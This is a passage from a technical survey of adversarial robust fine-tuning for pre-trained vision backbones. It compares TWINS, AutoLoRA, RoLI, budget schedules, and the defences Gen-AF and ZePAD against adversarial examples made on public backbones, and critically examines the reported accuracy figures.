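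Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training during adaptation also works from an ordinary backbone. Several papers from 2023 reported poor results, and one called robust pre-training "indispensable". Later experiments weaken that claim by showing that ordinary backbones can produce fairly robust models if the adopter trains the whole network for long enough and, in some cases, raises the attack budget gradually. Robust backbones still help most clearly when the adopter trains only a head.

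The robust accuracies in this section are for white-box attacks unless otherwise noted. Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF, a form of robust fine-tuning, to defend instead against adversarial examples made on the public backbone.

### How robust fine-tuning works

The adopter attaches a randomly initialised head to the backbone, chooses which weights to train and then follows Mądry and colleagues' procedure of attacking each batch with PGD and updating the chosen weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attack's gradient has to pass back through the whole backbone, including any frozen weights, to reach the image, so freezing the backbone saves little of the attack's computation.

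A common alternative loss, TRADES, trains on clean and attacked images together:

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked image, the divergence is 0.23. If the attack cuts the probability to 20% instead, the divergence is 1.15.

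Robust fine-tuning is harder than ordinary fine-tuning partly because adopters have little data. A standard set of flower photographs has 1,020 training images for 102 classes, ten per class. The model has to learn from these images both what each flower looks like and which changes to an image to ignore.

Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness can also conflict as training goals. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the clean and adversarial parts of the loss with respect to the backbone's weights. The similarity was low, and sometimes the gradients conflicted, so a step that reduced one part of the loss increased the other.

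Another difficulty is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks during training and then falls. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw this accuracy drop from 51.8% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 by the end of training.

### Training only the head

The most limited version freezes the backbone and trains only the head on attacked images. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) tried this early on with an ordinary DINO backbone in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, on which a linear head reached 97.3% clean accuracy. A linear head did poorly in adversarial training, so they used a head with three hidden layers.

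Adversarial training during adaptation worked only at small perturbation budgets, and accuracy collapsed as the budget rose. At a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), a two-dimensional plot of the features showed attacked images from different classes landing in the same region. This overlap would explain the collapse, although plotting 1,536-dimensional features in two dimensions can exaggerate how much they overlap.

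Suppose a backbone gives cats a feature value of 0 and dogs a value of 4, and an attack can move the value by up to 1.5. A head with its boundary at 1 would misclassify some attacked cats. Adversarial training could move the boundary to 2, which neither class can reach. But if the attack can move the value by up to 3, attacked cats can reach 3 and attacked dogs can reach 1. A value of 2 could then come from either class, and any head would misclassify one of them. Adding layers to the head wouldn't help, so the backbone would have to change to keep the two classes apart.

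Rando and colleagues got much better results when they trained the head on adversarial examples made in advance against a fixed copy of the classifier. The best head averaged 87.3% accuracy under several kinds of attack and lost only four points of clean accuracy. But they made the test examples against the original classifier, not the retrained one, so the 87.3% measures resistance to transferred examples. This result doesn't contradict the collapse, which occurred when each attack targeted the latest version of the head.

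Head-only training is much more useful on a robust backbone, whose features change less under attack. In Hua and colleagues' tests with ViT and Swin, training the head on attacked images instead of clean ones raised robust accuracy by 7 to 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. On Caltech-256 with Swin, the resulting model had 54.5% robust accuracy, compared with 49.1% for robust fine-tuning of the whole network. On CIFAR-10 it had only 37.3%, compared with 59.1% for robust fine-tuning.

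Hua and colleagues found that head-only adversarial training did well on tasks where an ordinary linear head was about as accurate on clean images as a fully fine-tuned model. Across 51 models on five data sets, the correlation between the two relative scores was 0.90. An adopter can therefore use two ordinary training runs to help predict which approach will work better, before generating any attacks.

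### TWINS, AutoLoRA and RoLI

Three methods try to preserve more of a robust backbone's protection while the whole model learns a new task. The obvious one penalises the model when its features on attacked images move away from those of the original backbone, which in theory would preserve the backbone's guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty brought no improvement on CIFAR-10 and reduced robust accuracy on Caltech-256. They got similar results when they kept training on the pre-training images as well. They suspect that both constraints were too strong and interfered with learning the new task.

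Their own method, TWINS, preserves only the pre-training statistics used in batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each input and divides the result by a standard deviation, both usually computed from the current batch. If the current batch has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, a value of 7 becomes 0.5. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 from pre-training, the same value becomes 2.

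TWINS runs two networks with the same weights. One uses the current batch's statistics and the other keeps those from robust pre-training. Each network processes half of the attacked images, and both losses update the shared weights. The adopter keeps only the network with the new statistics, so prediction takes no extra computation.

On five data sets with a robust ResNet-50, TWINS improved on plain adversarial training by an average of 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy fell slightly on two of the five. TWINS also reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 from 2.4 points to 0.8. It relies on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers don't use, so it would need to be modified for those backbones.

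Xu and colleagues designed AutoLoRA to separate the conflicting gradients. Attacked images pass through the backbone, while clean images pass through the backbone plus a low-rank branch. The clean loss can change the branch and the head but not the backbone. The full loss is

λ₁ · CE(clean, with branch) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(attacked, without branch) + λ₂ · KL(attacked, without branch; clean, with branch)

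The last term trains the backbone to give attacked images the predictions that the branch gives clean ones. The loss weights depend on a, the branch's accuracy on clean training images, with λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a. The emphasis therefore moves towards robustness as the branch learns the task. At 60% accuracy, for example, λ₁ is 0.4 and λ₂ is 3.6. The branch adds less than 5% to the number of trainable parameters, and the adopter discards it after training.

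AutoLoRA's accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over six data sets and two backbones, was about 1.2 points higher than that of TWINS and 1.8 points higher than that of plain robust fine-tuning. For every method, Xu and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. This probably makes all the figures slightly too high, though it shouldn't favour any one method.

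Hua and colleagues' method, RoLI, is an adversarial version of training the head before fine-tuning the whole model. It first trains the head on attacked images with the backbone frozen, then applies robust fine-tuning to the whole network or a small set of weights.

RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, averaged over five data sets and four ways of fine-tuning a robust Swin. With full fine-tuning, the gain in robust accuracy averaged 6.2 points, but most of it came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. Without that data set, the average gain was 2.6 points.

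Stanford Dogs is a weak test of transfer because its pictures come from ImageNet, and the backbone had already learned to classify them by breed. Head-only adversarial training reached 45.5% on this dataset, so the second stage of RoLI added almost nothing. On the bird photographs in CUB-200, RoLI reduced the robustness of all three parameter-efficient methods by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

### What happens without a robust backbone

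Liu and colleagues claim that robust pre-training is indispensable. They applied plain adversarial training to a ResNet-50 initialized with random, ordinarily pre-trained or robustly pre-trained weights. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, both in percent.

| Adopter's task | Random weights | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 49.0 / 31.8 | 64.7 / 39.9 | 75.9 / 48.4 |
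| CUB-200 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 65.7 / 26.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 7.3 / 3.6 | 42.0 / 13.3 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robust backbone was better on every task, but "indispensable" is too strong a word for these results. Robust accuracy with the ordinary backbone was between 67% and 82% of that with the robust one. On the birds and dogs, it was also far higher than with random weights.

This experiment didn't include TWINS itself. Xu and colleagues later ran both TWINS and AutoLoRA from ResNet-18 backbones with different pre-training budgets, where a budget of zero means ordinary pre-training. These are the AutoLoRA results, again as clean and robust accuracy at 8/255.

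| Pre-training budget | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 / 27.2 | 26.5 / 9.6 |
| 1/255 | 59.4 / 30.0 | 46.2 / 24.4 |
| 2/255 | 61.1 / 31.6 | 48.6 / 26.4 |
| 4/255 | 62.1 / 32.7 | 48.7 / 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 62.8 / 33.3 | 47.8 / 27.6 |

Without a robust backbone, AutoLoRA and TWINS both failed badly on the texture photographs, but the drop on CIFAR-100 was moderate. There, TWINS reached 26.2% robust accuracy from the ordinary backbone, about double the 13.3% from plain robust fine-tuning, but added only 0.3 points from the 4/255 backbone. TWINS therefore helped most on CIFAR-100 when the backbone had no robust statistics to preserve.

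One likely reason for the difference is the amount of data. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and the texture set has 2,760. With enough images, an adopter may be able to train robustness into a backbone that lacks it. Hua and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With ViT on CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 images, robust full fine-tuning gave 50.5% robust accuracy from an ordinary backbone and 51.6% from a robust one. On Caltech-256, with about 14,600 images, the figures were 25.9% and 36.7%.

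The table also shows that, on the textures, pre-training at 1/255 achieved more than four-fifths of the gain in robust accuracy from pre-training at 8/255. A developer worried about clean accuracy might therefore use a small budget and still help adopters who use robust fine-tuning. The evidence covers one small architecture and two tasks.

Hua and colleagues' evidence that RoLI needs a robust backbone is less direct. RoLI begins by adversarially training only the head, which left robust accuracy below 2% on ordinary backbones, so the second stage would start from a poor head. Parameter-efficient methods were also unreliable. Robust fine-tuning with LoRA on an ordinary ViT gave 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 1.1% on Caltech-256, where clean accuracy was no better. Using CLIP, which was pre-trained on far more data, didn't solve the problem.

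### Raising the budget gradually

These failures might come from the training procedure as much as from the backbone. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six ordinary backbones: ViT, Swin, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional network), and CLIP image encoders based on ViT and ConvNeXt. The tasks were to identify aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and the objects in Caltech-256.

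In standard robust fine-tuning, the attack uses its full budget from the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues found that this delays learning of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy immediately, but with a fixed budget of 4/255, clean validation accuracy didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation alone doesn't show that the delay lowers accuracy, because a difficult task could cause both.

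Their remedy is to let the model learn the task first. The budget at epoch t is

- 0, if t < T₁
- ε_g · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁), if T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε_g, if t ≥ T₂

where ε_g is the target budget. They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a target of 8/255, the model trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, faces a budget of 2.56/255 at epoch 20 and faces the full 8/255 from epoch 37.

The table shows some of the results at 4/255, again as clean and robust accuracy. The attack was ten-step APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

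| Backbone and task | Fixed budget | Rising budget |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT, cars | 4.9 / 3.0 | 86.7 / 58.6 |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| ViT, birds | 42.8 / 15.1 | 73.4 / 23.6 |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| Swin, dogs | 61.9 / 26.9 | 72.7 / 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.6 / 34.7 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and task. At 4/255, average clean accuracy rose from 38% to 76% and average robust accuracy from 21% to 36%. At 8/255, average clean accuracy rose from 19% to 69% and average robust accuracy from 8% to 22%.

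The schedule lowered robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations at 4/255 and in three at 8/255, by at most 5.3 points. These losses occurred where the fixed budget had already worked reasonably well, mostly on Caltech-256 and the dog dataset. The schedule mainly helps by preventing outright failure.

The gains don't seem to result from testing with a weak attack. When Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack for Swin on cars and aircraft, the scheduled models' robust accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

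The budget has to increase gradually. Training Swin on clean car images for 12 epochs and then jumping straight to 4/255 left clean accuracy at 1.9%. A steady rise from the first epoch to the last gave 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, close to the 84.7% and 43.2% from the standard schedule. Starting the rise at epoch 5 and finishing it at epoch 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy, so an adopter who cares most about robustness might prefer a faster rise than the one used for the main results. Choosing the budget at random each epoch worked much worse on the harder tasks.

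### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also proposed a measure called expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over every budget from zero to the target:

E = (1/ε_g) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_g

It equals the accuracy the model would have if the attacker's budget were a random number in that range. They estimate it from attacks at whole steps of 1/255. For a target of 4/255, the formula becomes

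E ≈ Acc₀/8 + (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃)/4 + Acc₄/8

where Acc₃, for example, is the accuracy at 3/255. The measure adds useful information, because two models with similar accuracy at zero and at the full budget can differ a lot in between. On expected robustness, the schedule won all 30 comparisons at both targets.

However, accuracy at the full budget counts for only an eighth of the total, or a sixteenth when the target is 8/255. Suppose one model has accuracies of 90%, 70%, 45%, 20% and 5% as the budget rises from 0 to 4/255, and another has 55%, 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%. The first has the higher expected robustness, 45.6% against 45.0%, although it fails almost completely at 4/255. Real attackers don't pick their budgets at random, since one who can use 4/255 without being noticed has no reason to use less.

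The Swin results on dogs show the same effect in a milder form. The schedule raised expected robustness from 44.2% to 48.5% but lowered robust accuracy at the full budget from 26.9% to 24.3%. An adopter who mostly sees clean images would prefer the scheduled model because its clean accuracy is 11 points higher, but one who faces a determined attacker would choose the fixed budget.

### Is robust pre-training indispensable?

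Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust versions of four of their architectures, so ordinary and robust backbones can be compared at 4/255. The comparison is between ordinary backbones fine-tuned with the schedule and robust backbones fine-tuned with a fixed budget, which usually gave the robust ones their highest robust accuracy.

| Architecture and task | Ordinary backbone, rising budget | Robust backbone, fixed budget |
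|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, aircraft | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech-256 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| ConvNeXt, cars | 88.9 / 57.7 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Swin, aircraft | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 |
| ViT, aircraft | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 76.6 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 48.8 |

The schedule nearly closed the gap in clean accuracy, and sometimes reversed it, but robust accuracy stayed 6 to 30 points lower. These results strongly favour a robust backbone for an adopter who wants the most robust model of a given architecture.

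An exception appears when the architecture and pre-training data can differ. The ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt, trained on about two billion image-caption pairs, reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on cars with the rising budget. It beat the robust ConvNeXt on both measures, though that model was pre-trained on only ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images. On aircraft and Caltech-256, the robust ConvNeXt still led by 11 and 14 points in robust accuracy. Broad pre-training can therefore substitute for robust pre-training, but not reliably.

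Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) report the broadest comparison in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. They applied the same robust fine-tuning to 40 backbones, five of them robust, on six small data sets. They used both the standard adversarial loss and TRADES, with training perturbations always limited to 4/255. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with ordinary damage such as blur, and under AutoAttack at three perturbation limits.

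After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best model came from an ordinary ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. The best robust backbone ranked ninth. Much of that difference may come from the pre-training data, since all five robust backbones were pre-trained only on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Comparing only ImageNet-1k backbones of the same architecture removes this advantage. The table gives average accuracy over all data sets and tests, calculated from the published totals.

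| Architecture | Standard loss: ordinary | Standard loss: robust | TRADES: ordinary | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 48.0 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 47.3 | 35.4 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| ViT-Base | 37.7 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 30.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 28.0 | 37.2 | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3 | 39.3 | 29.6 | 32.8 |

The robust backbone did better in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five. The differences depended strongly on architecture, with large gains for DeiT-Small, a compact vision transformer, and large drops for ViT-Base. These results are much less favourable to robust pre-training than those of Ngnawé and colleagues.

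The two studies measured different things. Heuillet and colleagues averaged results over clean images, damaged images, and two kinds of attack that the models hadn't trained against. An ordinary backbone may do well on the clean and damaged images, so it could match a robust one on this average and still be weaker under the attack that the adopter fears.

Better tuning under a fixed budget might also prevent some of the failures that the rising budget prevents. Both studies tested the CLIP ConvNeXt with a fixed budget and the standard loss. Ngnawé and colleagues got 3.1% clean accuracy on aircraft and 2.8% on cars, while Heuillet and colleagues averaged 51% across all six data sets, attacks included. If Heuillet's models had also failed on aircraft and cars, the other four data sets would have had to average about 76%, which is unlikely. Heuillet and colleagues allowed 140 minutes of tuning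 per configuration, compared with 30 for Ngnawé and colleagues, and let the backbone and the head learn at different rates.

Robust backbones did better when adaptation was limited. In a ranking based on each model's position in every test, they took the top four places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight when only the head was trained. After five epochs with the standard loss, average accuracy was 26% for the robust ConvNeXt-Tiny and 3% for the ordinary one. With head-only training, the robust DeiT-Small averaged 30% and the ordinary one 6%. ConvNeXt-Base was an exception, as its ordinary version had the higher average accuracy in both settings despite a lower rank. Fifty epochs of full fine-tuning gave far better models overall, and the best averaged 66%, compared with 30% for the best head-only model. A robust backbone can save an adopter some training, but in these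 tests it didn't make a short or head-only run as good as a long one.

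## Tests of defences built against backbone-made examples

Most robust fine-tuning prepares a model for white-box attacks. An adopter who keeps the adapted model's weights secret may worry more about adversarial examples made on the public backbone, which anyone can produce. Two recent defences, Gen-AF and ZePAD, are built to resist these examples. In their developers' tests, robust accuracy often stayed above 70% at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

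These results are weaker evidence than they look because ZePAD gets much of its protection from extra networks that the attacker hasn't targeted, and neither group tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it. The robust accuracies in this section are for examples made on public backbones, so they can't be compared with the white-box figures for robust fine-tuning.

### Why standard defences failed

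Before designing Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues tested several standard defences on a ResNet-18 backbone pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted to classify traffic signs. They attacked the models with AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to produce a universal perturbation, and with Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, which disturbs the earliest layers. None of the defences stopped either attack.

The first defence altered each image before it reached the model. Zhou and colleagues tried 19 transformations, including noise, blur, compression and weather effects, at five strengths. Even at the highest strength, AdvEncoder changed more than 40% of predictions under every transformation. Ban and Dong's perturbation changed more than 55% under every one except Gaussian blur. The transformations also reduced accuracy on clean images, by over 50% on average with the mildest fog and snow. Zhou and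 colleagues did not test diffusion-based purifiers because training one takes more computing power than they expect an adopter to have.

After adversarial training of the head alone, the attacks still had an average success rate above 50%, because the attacker had nearly the whole model. Pruning, which removes the least important weights, barely weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone. By then, clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%.

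The last defence was distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The researchers distilled ten backbones using the traffic sign images. Clean accuracy fell, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

Student models can inherit their teacher's weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), images made to fool a teacher also fooled its students 48% to 52% of the time, more often than they fooled an independently trained network. Images made on an unrelated network showed no such increase. The effect also disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, so a student with a different architecture may not inherit these weaknesses.

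An older defence paper, *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020), found that models trained from random weights resisted backbone-made examples much better than fine-tuned models but were often much less accurate. Its method avoids inheriting the backbone's weights by starting from random ones and transferring the backbone's knowledge through a noisy form of feature distillation. The paper reports clean accuracy competitive with fine-tuning.

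Zhou and colleagues give two explanations for the failures in their survey. The first is that the adopter's images differ from the pre-training images, which they think leaves clean and attacked images less distinct in feature space. The second is that large changes to the backbone's weights destroy useful features, while small changes leave the attacker's examples working. The results for head-only training and pruning fit the second explanation. The first is harder to judge because the survey used a single task and had no comparison with images closer to the pre-training data.

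### Gen-AF

Gen-AF fine-tunes the model in two stages, first for robustness and then for clean accuracy. In the first stage, it trains the whole model on attacked images, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.005 for the head, so that the head can learn quickly while the backbone changes slowly.

Accuracy depended heavily on the difference in learning rates. With a backbone pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to STL-10, these rates gave 77.8% clean and 75.9% robust accuracy after the first stage. Raising the backbone's rate to 0.001 reduced the figures to 56.1% and 54.9%, and raising it to 0.01 reduced them to 24.5% and 22.1%.

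The first stage also has a penalty that preserves the relations between images. For each pair of images, Gen-AF calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the cosine distance between their features. It does this once for the clean versions, giving a, and once for the attacked versions, giving b. The penalty is

Σ over pairs of [ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ]

If a is 0.4, the pair adds 0.005 to the penalty when the attack changes the relation to 0.35, and 0.31 when the attack changes it to 0.1. The penalty lets attacked features move as long as they keep roughly the same arrangement as the clean ones. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the clean features come from the model being trained, so only the low learning rate keeps the backbone near its original weights.

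In its second stage, Gen-AF looks for layers that contribute little to robustness. It shifts the weights of one layer at a time, within a set limit, in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images. Using clean images, it then trains only the 20% of layers whose shifts raised this loss the least. Training more layers in this stage raised clean accuracy but generally lowered robustness.

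The table gives averages over ten backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, calculated from the published results. The attack is AdvEncoder at 10/255.

| Adopter's task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF | Robust accuracy, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 74.0% |
| House numbers | 93.0% | 86.4% | 76.6% |
| STL-10 | 82.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
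| Animals | 80.0% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 57.3% | 81.4% | 72.9% |

Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points on three tasks and raised it by 5 to 24 points on the others. Adversarial training rarely improves clean accuracy, so the largest gains probably mean that ordinary training had left the comparison models far below the accuracy they could have reached.

Gen-AF also failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With a backbone pre-trained by NNCLR, a self-supervised method, the Gen-AF model for the 20 ImageNet classes had 84.4% clean accuracy, 72.1% under AdvEncoder, and only 14.2% under Ban and Dong's perturbation. That perturbation targets the earliest layers, which a low learning rate may leave almost unchanged.

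Zhou and colleagues also compared Gen-AF with ordinary forms of adversarial training, using an ImageNet backbone and STL-10. Gen-AF reached 68.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AdvEncoder, while TRADES reached 50.8% and 50.7%. The attack lowered TRADES's accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 6.4 for Gen-AF, but TRADES still scored lower under attack because it was a poor classifier to begin with. Better tuning might have helped it. In a separate test with a CIFAR-10 backbone, starting TRADES from pre-trained rather than random weights raised its accuracy by less than a point, so it was making almost no use of the pre-training.

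Gen-AF took 20.9 seconds per epoch in that test, compared with 60.9 for TRADES. One likely reason is that the published algorithm runs PGD once, before training starts, and reuses the resulting images instead of making new ones from the latest weights at every step. A model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples may learn to resist those and similar ones without becoming robust to new attacks made using its own weights.

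Patches needed an additional step. In a test on traffic signs, Zhou and colleagues applied the image transformations before passing the images to a Gen-AF model, which classified more than 90% of the patched images correctly. Without Gen-AF, the transformations had weakened the patches but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Gen-AF evidently made the model better at handling the transformed images.

### ZePAD's three networks

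Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, aimed to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. They say that Gen-AF cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7% in one case, but the first figure is for a CIFAR-10 backbone and the second is for an ImageNet one. The ordinary model with the ImageNet backbone scored 62.8%, so Gen-AF improved clean accuracy with that backbone.

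ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public backbones pre-trained with different kinds of self-supervision. The adopter tunes these two on attacked images, using a loss much like Gen-AF's, and trains the third encoder on clean local data. The idea is that a perturbation made for one backbone should work less well on the other encoders, while the third encoder preserves accuracy on clean images.

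Earlier work had also used several networks against this kind of attack. In the defence from *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the adapted model makes a first prediction, and the system uses that prediction to choose a few extra networks that accept or reject the input. With five such networks, the system resisted over 90% of adversarial inputs and lost less than 10% in accuracy.

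ZePAD always gives an answer, which is a weighted average of the three networks' probabilities. If mᵢ is the highest probability that network i gives to any class, its weight is

cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

Suppose the networks must classify an attacked image of a stop sign as either "stop" or "yield". The two tuned networks give "stop" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the clean network gives "yield" a probability of 0.6. The values of c are 2.99, 1.97 and 0.81, so the weights are 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. The combined probability of "stop" is about 0.80, compared with 0.70 from a plain average.

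This works if the networks that the attack fools are unsure. Lei and colleagues argue that they will be, because a network is more confident on inputs like its training data. But adversarial examples can make a network confidently wrong. Suppose the clean network wrongly gives "yield" 0.95 and the tuned networks each give "stop" 0.75. The clean network then gets a weight of 0.54, and the answer is "yield" with a probability of about 62%. A plain average would have chosen "stop" with 52%.

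The weighting made little difference. Across five backbones, mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.7% with the weighting and 75.8% with a plain average, and clean accuracy was nearly the same. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having three networks and from how the adopter trains them.

The extra networks increased prediction time by about 30% and raised memory use from 67 to 157 megabytes. These increases are small for ResNet-18 but would matter more for a backbone with billions of weights.

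### Tuning once for several tasks

Gen-AF has to run again for every new task. Lei and colleagues tested whether ZePAD's encoders could be reused after adversarial tuning on a single data set, adding only new heads for each task. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AdvEncoder, as percentages averaged over 11 CIFAR-10 backbones.

| Adopter's task | Undefended | ZePAD tuned on the same task | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
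|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| House numbers | 66.4 / 13.1 | 94.6 / 87.0 | 77.1 / 59.5 |
| Animals | 88.5 / 54.2 | 98.1 / 88.5 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1 / 33.2 | 73.4 / 62.5 | 65.3 / 51.3 |
| STL-10 | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 73.2 |

Tuning on CIFAR-10 kept roughly 60% to 65% of the gain in robust accuracy on the first four tasks, and all of it on STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. An adopter with many tasks could save a lot of training this way but would lose 11 to 27 points of robust accuracy on tasks unlike the tuning data.

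ZePAD's gains in clean accuracy depend heavily on the baseline. On house numbers, it scored 28 points higher than the undefended models, which reached only 66.4%. But Zhou and colleagues got 93.0% from ordinary training with a similar set of CIFAR-10 backbones, less than two points below ZePAD.

Lei and colleagues report even larger gains in clean accuracy after tuning on traffic signs, including 21.7 points on CIFAR-10. They say the backbones in this experiment were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, but the undefended figures are identical to those they give elsewhere for ImageNet backbones. If the backbones were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD's 91.4% should be compared with 93.3%, which makes it a small loss of 1.9 points.

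### How much depends on an unknown backbone

In the main tests, the attacker knew only one of the two public backbones, which may have helped ZePAD. An ablation, which removes parts of the defence in turn, suggests how much. It used the animal photographs and a backbone pre-trained with DINO. The undefended model had 35.5% robust accuracy. Combining the three encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.4%, and adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10 raised it to 74.7%.

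About three-fifths of the improvement thus came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't used. Removing the clean encoder from the full system lowered robust accuracy only to 72.5%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, below the undefended model's 85.0%. This supports Lei and colleagues' view that this encoder mainly protects clean accuracy.

The benefit of an unattacked network was even clearer when Lei and colleagues used adversarially tuned CLIP encoders to protect smaller backbones. On STL-10, robust accuracy rose from 56.5% to 92.1% and clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 96.8%. Much of the improvement may simply reflect CLIP's own accuracy, since CLIP is a far stronger model than the ones it was protecting.

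Lei and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box test on ten pairs of backbones. The attacker knows both public backbones and their pre-training data but doesn't have the tuned weights, the local encoder or the weighted vote, so this is a backbone-only attack with two backbones.

When the attacker knew both backbones, ZePAD's robust accuracy averaged 80.7% on traffic signs, 89.1% on house numbers and 86.8% on animals, but only 52.4% on the 20 ImageNet classes, where the weakest backbone pair scored 30.8%. On traffic signs and house numbers, ZePAD did slightly better than when the attacker knew only one backbone. An attacker who knows both can ignore one, so the extra knowledge can't help the defence. The increase may have come from differences in the backbone pairs tested, or from the attack making poor use of the second backbone.

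The undefended models in this test, which apparently combined the same pairs without tuning, did much worse. The combination of DINO and SwAV, another self-supervised backbone, had only 11.4% robust accuracy on animals. The untuned combination in the ablation had scored 59.4% when the attacker knew only DINO. The two combinations contained different encoders, but the contrast suggests that variety by itself protects mainly against an attacker who doesn't know the second backbone. After adversarial tuning on the animal photographs, ZePAD with DINO and SwAV kept 88.0%, so its protection doesn't depend only on keeping the second backbone secret.

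Results from the same group's targeted attack are another reason not to assume that two backbones have different weaknesses just because their pre-training methods differ. Lei and colleagues trained attack generators on each of four ResNet-18 encoders and tested the examples on encoders with other kinds of self-supervised pre-training. On average, the other encoders gave the attacker's chosen label 56% to 81% of the time, depending on the source encoder, though individual pairs ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%.

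Robust accuracy also fell when the attacker exceeded the budget used in the main tests. On CIFAR-10, the average across five backbones was 79.5% at 10/255 and 57.8% at 16/255. The decline was fairly gradual, but these perturbations were still universal ones made on a public backbone.

### Training on stronger examples

The choice of training examples can matter as much as the defence's design. Zheng and colleagues adapted three vision transformers to CIFAR-10 and trained them either on examples from their own Downstream Transfer Attack, which perturbs each image separately, or on Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. They trained with perturbations of 4/255 to preserve clean accuracy and tested with perturbations of 10/255.

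| Backbone | Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Downstream Transfer Attack | Accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Downstream Transfer Attack | 90.5% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| AugReg | Ban and Dong | 97.7% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| DINO | Downstream Transfer Attack | 89.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
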